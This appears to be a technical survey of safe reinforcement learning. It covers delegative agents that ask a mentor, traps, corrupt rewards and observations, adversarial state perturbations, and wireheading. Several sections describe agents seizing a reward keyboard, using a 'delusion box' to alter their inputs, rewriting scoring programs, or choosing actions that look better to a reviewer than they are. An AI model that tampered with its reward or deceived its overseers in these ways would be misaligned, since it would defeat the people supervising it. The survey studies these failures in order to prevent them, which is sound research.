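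Suppose that in some partly corrupt states the advisor understates the loss by up to δ per step, which adds up to about δt over a horizon of t steps. The advisor must overstate the loss of the actions that lead to those states by at least as much. For t = 1,000 and δ = 0.0001, the overstatement must be at least about 0.1, or a tenth of the highest possible total reward. An advisor can therefore be somewhat unreliable in certain states if sufficiently reluctant to enter them.

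Kosoy has also outlined a limit on how far the agent's policy may depart from the advisor's. Her proposed measure resembles the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which depends on the largest factor by which the agent makes any outcome more likely than the advisor does. Quantilisation limits the same factor. If the advisor's policy loses long-run value slowly, so does any policy close enough to it, and the agent would look for the best policy within the limit.

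### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed these assumptions with Kosoy online after writing about her work. He first questioned the focus on traps, because he thought an AI system was very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident. He worried more about a system that deliberately works against people.

Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes also involve ignorance. An agent that takes over its own reward channel, for example, does not know the true model of corruption. An agent can also be misled by a malign hypothesis, which predicts everything correctly until a critical moment and then makes a false prediction that leads the agent to take a catastrophic action. Because other hypotheses disagree at that moment, the agent delegates to the advisor, whose choice shows that the malign hypothesis is false.

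The three-room example supports her first case. The second works only if the true hypothesis is still on the agent's list. Until the critical moment, the true and malign hypotheses make the same predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If the prior favours the malign hypothesis by more than about 1/η to 1, the agent discards the true one before that moment.

Shah's main objection is that the designers need the right set of hypotheses. Kosoy answered that any very capable AI system needs a rich prior that favours simple explanations, and that such a system must model people anyway, so modelling the advisor adds little difficulty. Shah was not convinced, because he expected far more hypotheses to produce capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe. He also doubted that real systems would have an explicit prior. Kosoy responded that they don't need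 one, because by "prior" she means whatever probability distribution gives an algorithm its best bound on Bayesian regret.

Her answer is plausible for predicting what the advisor will do, since the agent can test those predictions. It is weaker for corruption, because the theorem requires the advisor to stay out of corrupt states under every hypothesis, and a realistic model of people would include hypotheses under which they sometimes enter such states. The regret bound also grows roughly with N^(3/2), so 100 times as many hypotheses make it about 1,000 times larger.

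*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a later overview of Kosoy's research programme, partly supports Shah. It acknowledges that when an agent has realistic computing power, we can't assume its hypotheses include the true environment, and that reinforcement learning theory for this case is much less developed than for simpler kinds of learning.

Shah also asked about plans the advisor does not understand. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor does not realise it is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that the advisor would not build complicated things without understanding them, so the agent could not either. To keep this from being too restrictive, the advisor could write down their reasoning in a diary before acting on a complicated plan. The agent would then also have to write an explanation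 before acting, one the advisor could have written and would find convincing.

She conceded that this is not enough, because the agent could write down every argument for a plan and none against it. She hoped to strengthen the defence with ideas from debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Shah thought this was a good direction.

The formal definition gives less protection than Kosoy's reply suggests. It allows any action that the advisor takes with positive probability, however small. If the agent builds the gadget through many ordinary steps, an advisor who fails to see the danger might take each of them, and such an advisor is not sane. Limiting how much more likely the whole sequence can be under the agent than under the advisor fits her intuition better, because a person would almost never produce the complete design by chance.

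Shah asked whether delegation is safer than having a person review all of the AI system's actions, or only takes less human effort. Kosoy said that the current version is more or less equivalent to review by a conservative reviewer, but with less effort. In the version with a limit on divergence, the agent would instead imitate the advisor on their "best day".

Ignoring constants, a horizon of 100 million steps requires about 100 delegations instead of 100 million reviews. Delegation also has a safety advantage. An agent can learn to choose actions that look better to a reviewer than they are, but an advisor chooses an action without seeing a proposal. Some of this advantage would be lost with the diary, because the advisor would have to judge arguments written by the agent.

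### Later work

Kosoy says she starts with strong assumptions and then removes them. In 2021 she proposed a variant in which a person works on a task and regularly estimates how likely they are, without further help, to succeed or fail by various times. The agent learns which actions raise the estimated chance of success and delegates when unsure. This replaces some assumptions about the person's actions with assumptions about their estimates, which must be well calibrated.

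By 2023, Kosoy's programme had widened into a general mathematical theory of agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still lists traps as an open problem because they make finding the policy with the highest expected reward NP-hard, even with a few simple hypotheses. It is also unclear what an agent should be able to learn in environments with traps.

The Expanding Safety Envelope, a proposed research direction, starts from actions that designers know to be safe. By exploring these, the agent may discover further safe actions, which it can explore in turn. As with SafeMDP, researchers would compare the agent only with what it could safely discover, in this case the best policy limited to the initial actions and those it could safely discover from them. With a rich prior, the agent could identify new safe actions only approximately.

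The overview also describes an informal proposal called Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI system infers a person's goals and pursues them more effectively than the person could. The system would infer these goals only from the person's life before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by manipulating the person. This handles a corrupt advisor without requiring the advisor to avoid corruption later.

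Most of the 2025 and 2026 posts linked from the programme's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* are about training new researchers. They include a February 2025 call for interest in a mentorship programme, October 2025 lectures on statistical learning theory, and a January 2026 invitation to apply for mentorship with Kosoy at PIBBSS, a research organisation.

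## Asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

Kosoy's agent decides when to delegate by comparing a finite list of hypotheses. A robot in a real building almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, and its designers may be unable to list everything it could face. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead use a measure of similarity, so that their agent asks a mentor whenever its situation is too different from those it has already asked about. They prove that the agent can do almost as well as the mentor in an environment with traps and infinitely many states, while asking on a shrinking share of its steps. The paper is a later version of the one that described the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

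### Avoiding catastrophe

The result builds on a simpler model from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), in which an agent's only task is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step the agent observes an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

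When mistakes cannot be undone, the total risk an agent takes over T steps must go to zero as T grows. Sublinear regret does not guarantee this. If the total risk grows as √T, the average risk per step goes to zero, but a run of a million steps has a total risk of 1,000 and almost certainly ends in disaster. The agent also never observes payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

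To learn anything about a new input, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If π is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Doing at x what the mentor would do at x′ therefore costs at most L times the distance between them.

This assumption alone does not make the problem solvable. To show this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk, and the other has a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Because the risk is zero at the edges, the safe action can differ freely from section to section, so an answer in one section does not help identify the safe action in the next.

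Suppose L is 1, there are 30,000 sections, and the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million steps. The wrong action's risk of catastrophe is at most 1 in 60,000 and averages 1 in 120,000. The agent has to guess in at least 29,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action about 480,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e⁻⁴, or 2 percent, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. By the general theorem, the worst-case regret of any algorithm with a sublinear number of queries goes to 1, the highest possible value, as T grows.

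The mentor's policy in this example is too irregular to learn. The 2024 paper proves that the agent succeeds if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, where catastrophes cannot happen. If inputs have n dimensions, total regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets, a question the 2025 theorem answers.

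### What the 2025 theorem assumes

The theorem does not hold for every MDP. It covers those that meet four conditions, whether or not they contain traps:

- The agent observes its state completely and can measure exactly how far it is from states it has asked about. It starts without any knowledge of the transitions.
- The mentor follows one fixed policy, which need not be optimal. When asked, they show the action this policy takes in the current state.
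- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class is learnable.
- Local generalisation holds for transitions. Taking the mentor's action from a nearby state instead of the right one changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most L times the distance.

"Learnable" here means that the policy class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of states on which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each state. The states must also not be too concentrated, so that no one can keep choosing exactly the states where the agent is least certain. If the class meets the more demanding condition of finite Littlestone dimension, an adversary can choose the states.

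Suppose a robot drives along corridors whose wetness w varies at random between 0 and 1. It can drive fast or slowly, and driving slowly is always safe. When w exceeds a threshold θ, driving fast makes the robot fall down the stairs with probability w − θ, and it can't recover from the fall. The mentor drives fast below θ and slowly above it. The robot knows that the mentor uses a threshold, but not its value. The class of threshold policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes the mentor drive slowly on the drier of two floors and fast on the wetter one.

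Local generalisation holds with L = 1, so if the robot has seen the mentor drive fast at a wetness within 0.01 of the current level, driving fast now carries a risk of at most 0.01.

The condition is strong because it requires two actions to have nearly the same effect wherever the mentor switches between them in nearby states. If driving fast became fatal with certainty just above θ, no value of L would be large enough. Plaut and colleagues reply that the states can be encoded differently. If a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray is much more dangerous than a 3-millimetre one, a good encoding would place them far apart. The agent needs only the distances, not the whole encoding, but to supply them, someone or something must already recognise that the two cases differ.

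Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, where each follows its own trajectory from the same starting state.

### The three reductions

The proof is a reduction, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. In three steps, it converts an algorithm for predicting the mentor's actions into one that earns reward in environments with traps.

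The first reduction makes the predictor ask less often. An ordinary online learner sees the correct answer after every prediction. The new algorithm asks at random, with probability k/T at each step, and shows the learner only those steps. They are a random sample, so if the learner makes R errors on about k sampled steps, it makes about R · T/k over the whole run. R grows only like log k under the assumption that some policy in the class always matches the mentor. Without this assumption, typical learners make about √k more errors than the best policy in their class. Plaut and colleagues found that this was too many for the last step of the proof.

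The second reduction adds a check before the agent acts. The algorithm follows the predictor's proposed action only if it has stored a state within distance ε of the current one where the mentor took the same action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, carries out the mentor's action and stores the answer. With this check, a wrong action can add a risk of at most Lε, but the agent must store roughly 1/εⁿ answers per action to cover the space. The 2024 paper combined the same check with one particular predictor, whereas this reduction works with any predictor that is good enough.

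The third reduction needs no change to the algorithm. Imagine that the agent and the mentor start together and have the same luck. They remain in the same states until a wrong action separates them. If the agent takes M wrong actions on average, the chance that they ever separate is at most LεM. Separation costs at most T in reward, and the wrong actions themselves cost at most 1 each, so

regret ≤ M + T · LεM.

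Plaut and colleagues reach this bound by comparing the distributions of states that the agent and the mentor visit. They split regret into a part due to being in worse states and a part due to taking worse actions in the same states. The first part matters most because it contains the factor T.

With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor in the regret. The exponent is below 1, so both are sublinear in T.

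### How quickly the agent stops asking

The wetness of the floor is a single number, so n is 1 and both quantities grow as T^(3/4). The table sets all constants and logarithms to 1.

| Steps | Queries | Share of steps with a query | Distance that counts as familiar | Wrong actions | Added risk of the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1% | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% |
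| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Making the run 10,000 times longer increases the number of queries only 1,000-fold. The robot takes more wrong actions in a longer run, but each is so much less dangerous that the total risk falls. This is possible because the robot chooses ε according to how long it will run. Regret per step is about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for the three run lengths.

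The 2024 algorithm makes a different trade. Over a trillion steps, it would ask 10 billion times and add a risk of 0.01 percent.

The rates get much worse as the number of state dimensions, n, grows. The share of steps with a query is T^(−1/(2n+2)), so it falls to 10 percent only after 10^(2n+2) steps, or 10²² steps with ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as barely sublinear when n is large and suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it would not have to cover the whole space with queries. Traps are not the reason for the slow rate, since a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko for infinite state spaces has the same exponent even though it assumes that every error is recoverable.

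### Corrupt rewards and deceived mentors

The algorithm never uses the observed reward, so a false reward cannot mislead the agent, and the regret bound holds for the true reward however badly the observed one is corrupted. For example, if the mentor always sends the cleaning robot to the kitchen, an observed reward of 1 in the shower does not change what the robot does. Plaut and colleagues do not discuss reward corruption. They left rewards out because the proof works without them.

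This does not contradict the No Free Lunch theorem, which measures regret against the informed policy. A mentor who chooses the kitchen in both an environment and its mirror image performs well in one and badly in the other, and the agent matches the mentor in both. However, the agent cannot find out that it could do better than the mentor. Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor, but it needs a reliable reward function.

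A deceived mentor is a bigger problem. If the mentor sees the false reading and believes the shower needs cleaning, they go there, and so does the robot. The theorem still holds because the robot's regret against the mentor is close to zero, but the robot loses 0.8 at every step compared with the informed policy. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the mentor. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI for the task if no available mentor is almost always safe.

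If someone tampers with the mentor's answers on the way to the agent, the theorem no longer applies, because the answers the agent sees may not match any fixed policy in the class. In an unfamiliar state, the agent carries out the answer at once and permanently stores it as evidence that the action is acceptable nearby. In the corridor example, the robot carries out on the order of 10,000 such answers in 100 million steps. If one in 10,000 were false, it should expect about one false instruction, and an instruction to drive fast on a soaked floor could end the run.

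An agent with false information about the state can fail to be cautious even when the mentor makes no mistakes. A wetness sensor stuck at 0.1 makes every floor look familiar and dry, so the robot drives fast and does not ask for help. Plaut and colleagues liken having the exact distances their method requires to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building such a detector remains a major open problem.

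The 2025 theorem covers traps and corrupt rewards together, but only if the mentor is honest and the agent observes the state accurately. No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to allow traps when the mentor or the state signal can also be corrupt. Kosoy's 2017 theorem for locally sane advisors does allow advice to fail in corrupt states, but it requires that the advisor never lead the agent into such a state.

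### An agent that assumes the worst

An agent that does use rewards can be cautious by expecting little from anything new. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent with a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history. The agent updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and then does the following at each step:

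1. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy whose expected discounted reward is highest in the worst of these models. This reward is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculates how much that mentor would earn in that world.
4. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

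In the earlier example of a corridor with two rooms whose doors lock, suppose the reward per step is 1 in the good room, 0.01 in the bad room and 0.1 in the corridor. The robot assigns equal probability to the good room being on the left or the right, so both models are in its set. Entering either room has a worst-case value of 0.01, so the robot stays in the corridor, where it gets 0.1.

Suppose the robot also assigns equal probability to the mentor entering the left or the right room. Half the time, the mentor it draws enters the good room of the world it draws and earns about 1. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the robot defers with probability 0.45 in those cases, or on about 22 percent of all steps until the mentor has chosen a room.

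Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap would meet the guarantee, because the mentor could do no better from there. Their safety theorem has to rule out this case separately.

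The theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a fall down the stairs. For the true world-model μ, let μ_E be a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, the evidence cannot distinguish the two. If μ_E is among the models the agent considers, causing E has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

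(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the probability the agent gave μ_E at the start. Designers do not need to describe E, but some model in the agent's set must be able to compute whether it has happened.

This protection can require extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is one in a million and designers accept a 1 percent chance of failure, β must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is intractable unless its models are very simple. The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor flips a fair coin. For any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

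Corrupt rewards threaten this agent because its models predict observed reward. In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose reward a person types on a keyboard. One model predicts that reward will equal the number typed, and another that it will equal the person's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would expect little reward from doing so, because under the second model the person would be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter.

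The argument works best for tampering that has never happened. Suppose the mentor once takes the robot through the shower, and the robot observes a reward of 1 there. Models that predicted a low reading lose their probability, and entering the shower is no longer unprecedented. The robot might still hesitate to stay longer than the mentor did, if β is high enough to keep a model in which a longer stay ends badly. But the guarantee that the robot will match the mentor concerns observed reward, so a robot that stayed in the shower forever would satisfy it.

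### Safety in the limit and over a lifetime

Cohen also questioned how strong any such guarantee can be. His online post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* starts from his earlier result that a certain agent becomes "benign" in the limit with probability 1. He would have preferred an agent that is safe throughout its lifetime, but thought this very difficult to prove for any design.

He imagines a value learner that correctly understands which observations are evidence of what humanity would want on reflection. It could presumably learn almost any goal, depending on what it observed, so some sequence of observations would teach it a disastrous one. If faults in its sensors or memory can produce that sequence with any probability above zero, nobody can prove that the agent is safe for its whole life with probability 1. Safety in the limit may still be provable, because random faults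 average out over unlimited time.

One commenter objected to the title, arguing that Cohen had shown only that nobody yet had a concrete result for value learning stronger than safety in the limit. This commenter expected a bound like those common in learning theory, where by time T the agent is within ε of the best behaviour with probability 1 − δ, and δ depends on ε and T. Another commenter asked Cohen to state his assumptions. Kosoy pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, which already had a regret bound.

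The objection to the title is fair, because a guarantee can be very strong without holding with probability 1. If a disaster requires 1,000 specific bits to flip, and each flips independently with a probability of one in a billion, the chance of disaster is 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰. The 2025 theorem also gives a guarantee of this kind, since it bounds the risk that the agent adds to the mentor's over the whole run.

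These small probabilities depend on faults being random and independent. A value learner that relied on the wet sensor in the shower would receive the misleading sequence with certainty, and δ would not shrink no matter how long it ran.

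## Corrupted, missing and manipulated observations

The cleaning robot in the shower gets a false reward reading but correctly observes that it is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens if an agent's observations of its state can also be corrupt, or if its actions influence the corruption.

Researchers have since used mostly separate models to study readings that arrive late or not at all, readings that an adversary alters, and readings that the agent itself alters. These models compare the agent with different standards, so an agent can have no regret by one standard and still lose reward at every step by another.

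### A blank reading and a false one

Suppose a robot has to cross a hatch in the floor to reach the kitchen. At each step the hatch is open with probability 0.1, independently of earlier steps. The robot can wait, which earns no reward, or cross. If it crosses while the hatch is closed, it reaches the kitchen and earns a reward of 1 at every later step. If it crosses while the hatch is open, it falls in and never earns anything again. A sensor reports the state of the hatch over a radio link that loses one message in five.

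If the robot sees a blank whenever a message is lost, it can wait until it reads "closed". It reads "closed" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at each step, so it waits 0.39 steps on average, compared with 0.11 with a perfect link. The lost messages reduce its total reward by about 0.28, however long the run.

Now suppose the link loses the same messages, but the robot's software fills every gap with "closed". The robot reads "closed" at 92 percent of steps, and at 2 percent of steps it reads "closed" while the hatch is open. If it crosses at the first "closed", it falls with probability 2/92, or about 2.2 percent, and its expected loss over 10,000 steps is about 217.

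Looking again would help if the hatch stayed unchanged for a few steps and the link lost each message independently of the others. Waiting for three "closed" readings in a row would then reduce the risk to about 0.09 percent. If the sensor itself were stuck at "closed", the risk would be 10 percent no matter how often the robot looked.

The loss of 217 is regret relative to a policy that observes the hatch directly. The robot has no regret relative to the best policy that receives the same filled-in messages, because a later "closed" message would be no more reliable than the first.

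### Delayed and missing states

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the second standard in *Efficient RL with Impaired Observability*. They compare the agent with the best executable policy, which knows the environment but receives only the readings the agent would receive.

The agent acts for K episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions. It observes each state and reward after a delay, which can be random and can depend on the state and action. These observations arrive in order, at most one per step, and the agent receives any outstanding ones when the episode ends. During an episode, it therefore knows an old state and the actions it has taken since.

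One could treat every such combination as a state in a larger MDP, but there can be around S · A^H of them. With 10 states, four actions and 20 steps, that is about 10¹³, and the regret bound of a standard algorithm would grow accordingly. Chen and colleagues avoid this because the agent only has to learn the one-step transitions of the original environment and the distribution of delays. It can then calculate how each combination leads to the next. For large K, its regret is with high probability at most of order

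H⁴ · √(SAK),

apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode goes to zero, and the dependence on S, A and K is as good as for an agent that sees every state immediately. Computing the policy still takes an effort that grows like S · A^H.

If no delay exceeds D steps, the leading term of the bound is (D + 1)^(5/2) · √(H³SAK). Delays of up to three steps therefore make this term 32 times larger than with no delay.

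Delay can reduce reward even when regret is low, because the best executable policy suffers from the delay too. Chen and colleagues construct a two-state environment where a delay of d steps loses no reward but a delay of d + 1 steps loses half. The initial state persists until step d + 1, the only step with a reward, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the state. With a delay of d steps, the first reading arrives just in time, but with one more step of delay the agent has to guess. By their measure, an agent that guesses has no regret, since no executable policy can do better. If transitions are deterministic, delay does not reduce reward, because the agent can work out the present state from an old one.

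In one model of missing readings, each step's state and reward arrive with probability at least λ₀ and are otherwise lost for good. The agent has to see two consecutive states to learn about a transition, which happens with probability about λ₀² when few readings arrive. The regret bound therefore grows by a factor of about 1/λ₀², or 100 if one reading in ten arrives. A second algorithm has a bound that grows more slowly with the number of states, but it needs a high arrival rate, above 75 percent if there are four actions.

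In these models, every reading that arrives is correct and the agent knows when one is missing, so it never has to detect false readings. The models also assume that the chance of losing a reading doesn't depend on how the environment's state changes. A camera that fails mostly in shower steam would violate this assumption, and the readings that arrived would give a biased picture of the flat.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

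*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model for cases where the agent sees its state but sometimes not its reward. For example, if the supervisor of a kitchen-cleaning robot goes home, a clean kitchen still earns the same reward, but the robot no longer observes that reward.

A monitored MDP consists of two linked processes, one for the environment and one for the monitor, which determines what the agent sees. At each step the agent acts on both, then receives either the environment's true reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "not observed". The agent tries to maximise total reward, including the rewards it doesn't see and any penalties for using the monitor.

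In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a small coin lies closer to the agent than a large one, and the agent sees what coins are worth only after it has pressed a button. An optimistic agent assumes that both unseen rewards are as high as possible, so it collects the nearer coin. It doesn't learn the coin's value by doing so, and it keeps collecting the small coin forever. To find out what the coins are worth, it has to press the button, which itself earns no reward.

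Some rewards may never be visible, whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot tell apart environments that differ only in these rewards. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the agent with the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy for the environment where every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value.

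In the flat, a reward sensor that went blank in the shower would therefore do much less harm than one that showed 1. The robot would treat the shower as worth 0 and stay in the kitchen, where it earns 0.8. If the shower's true reward were 1, the robot would earn 0.2 less per step than the informed policy, but no less than the minimax-optimal one.

The difficulty is to decide when to give up looking. An agent that assumes the worst about unseen rewards too early will never discover the ones it could have seen. Kazemipour and colleagues alternate between two kinds of episode:

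- In an *observe* episode, the agent seeks out rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts at the same action in the same state, it takes the chance of success to be at most 1 − e^(−β/n), where β is a constant. With β = 5, this is 39 percent after 10 attempts and 0.5 percent after 1,000.
- In an *optimise* episode, the agent is optimistic about rewards it has seen at least once and assumes the minimum for all others.

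They prove that, with high probability, the agent is within ε of the minimax-optimal policy at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number is of order

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ),

where H is the maximum episode length, γ the discount factor and ρ the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. For γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is 10¹⁰, and Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not suggest practical settings. They tune the constants by hand in their experiments.

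In one test the agent had to reach a treasure chest worth 1 while avoiding a snake worth −10 and several tiles that were also worth −10 but whose reward the agent could never observe. The new algorithm learned to avoid these tiles, even when the monitor revealed other rewards only 5 percent of the time. The previous best algorithm kept visiting them because it never corrected its random initial guesses about their value, though it would eventually have succeeded if it had started with pessimistic guesses. The new algorithm did better than the previous one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well on the other five.

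Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use neural networks to predict hidden rewards from visible ones in similar states. This can allow an agent to do well even where some rewards are never visible. The network may also extrapolate wrongly, so they add a method that makes the agent cautious when its predictions are uncertain. If no reward is visible anywhere, the network has nothing to generalise from, and the 2025 version of the paper calls the problem hopeless.

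All these results assume a truthful monitor, which either shows the true reward or hides it. Kazemipour and colleagues introduce this assumption to exclude cases such as a monitor that always shows 0. An agent can learn that a reward is hidden because it sees ⊥ every time, but it has no comparable sign that a reward is false.

### An adversary who alters what the agent sees

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP, which models false information about the state by adding an adversary ν to an MDP. When the true state is s, the agent sees ν(s) and chooses its action based on that, but the environment transitions from s. The adversary can only show states from a set B(s), such as positions within a few metres of the true one, and always shows the same state for a given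 s.

A state-adversarial MDP differs from a robust MDP, though both model worst cases. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities may be as bad as possible. For example, a robust MDP fits a robot whose wheels carry a heavier load, while a state-adversarial MDP fits one whose navigation system reports the wrong position.

For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the states it can show the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses this to train an adversary alongside the agent, in preparation for attacks that alter the agent's observations after training. The 2026 work on Q-learning with corrupted states addresses a separate problem, poisoned training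 data.

Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues use an example with three rooms to prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state. In each room the agent can stay or move on to the next one, and the adversary can show it any of the three. The agent earns 1 for moving on from room 1 or for staying in room 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. (The published list of transitions swaps some of the actions, but the published values fit this version.) The discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible value is 100. The fourth row is a further calculation for the same example.

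| Policy, with the worst adversary | Value from room 1 | Value from room 2 | Value from room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on if it sees room 1, otherwise stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 at every step | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The policy in the first row would earn 100 from every room if the agent saw which room it was in. The adversary reduces this to 0 by showing room 2 when the agent is in room 1, and room 1 when it is in any other room.

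No policy in this example is best in every state. To be best in room 2, a policy must earn 100 from there, like the policy that always stays. It must then stay with certainty whatever it sees, because the adversary can show it any room. But such a policy earns nothing from room 1, where tossing a coin earns 50. The example also shows that randomising can be necessary, since no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss in all three rooms. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

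This result covers policies that depend only on the agent's current observation, and it requires one policy to be best from every starting state. If designers knew that the agent always started in room 2, they could choose the policy that stays.

Zhang and colleagues do not measure regret. They compare a policy's value under attack with the value of the same policy without an adversary, and prove that the loss is at most

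2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · r · d.

Here r is the largest reward in absolute value, and d is the largest total variation distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in a false one that the adversary could show instead. For γ = 0.99 and r = 1, the factor in front of d is 19,802. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if d is below about 0.005.

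Its practical use is to guide training. Zhang and colleagues penalise a policy for acting differently on similar observations, and report much better resistance to attacks in tests across 10 environments. The coin toss takes this too far. It behaves the same everywhere, so the adversary cannot harm it, but it also makes no use of what it observes.

An agent without memory cannot learn that its observations are wrong, but one with memory sometimes could. If it stayed in what looked like room 2 and earned nothing, it would know that something was wrong. It loses this evidence if the observed reward is also corrupt. An agent that is in room 1 but observes room 2 and a reward of 1 at every step has the same history as an agent that is really in room 2. The argument behind the No Free Lunch theorem then applies to states as well as rewards.

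### Agents that alter their own observations

An agent can also be the cause of its false readings. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", which lets an agent change its inputs in any way it likes before they reach it. They consider four agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes every computable environment into account:

- A reinforcement learning agent wants high reward, so it sets its reward input to the maximum.
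- A goal-seeking agent wants to reach a goal that its designers defined by its inputs, so it produces those inputs.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its inputs correctly, and makes them easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to learn about its environment. It has no lasting use for the box, because inputs it has chosen itself tell it nothing new.

The reinforcement learning agent may know that its readings are false and still prefer them, like the RL agent that goes to the shower whatever it believes about the sensor. LessWrong's *delusion box* article explains that the agent's utility depends only on its inputs, so it would replace them whatever happened in the outside world. Ring and Orseau do not measure regret, but such an agent would have zero regret measured in observed reward, however much true reward it lost.

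In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposes that an agent calculate utility from its model of the environment instead of directly from its inputs. Such a robot would predict that the delusion box leaves the kitchen dirty, so it would have no reason to use it. Hibbard acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a poor one would have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

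His reply is reasonable for an agent that is already competent, but it does not solve the problem of corrupt state signals. The agent builds its model from observations. If those observations are wrong in a consistent way, the model can predict every future observation correctly and still misdescribe the kitchen.

### Reward tampering in causal diagrams

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ask when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to the reward it is trying to maximise.

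A cleaning robot's actions change the state of the kitchen, a camera records the kitchen, and a scoring program computes the reward from the image. The robot can tamper with this process in two ways. In reward function tampering, it rewrites the scoring program. In reward function input (RF-input) tampering, it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information, for example by putting a picture of a clean kitchen in front of the camera.

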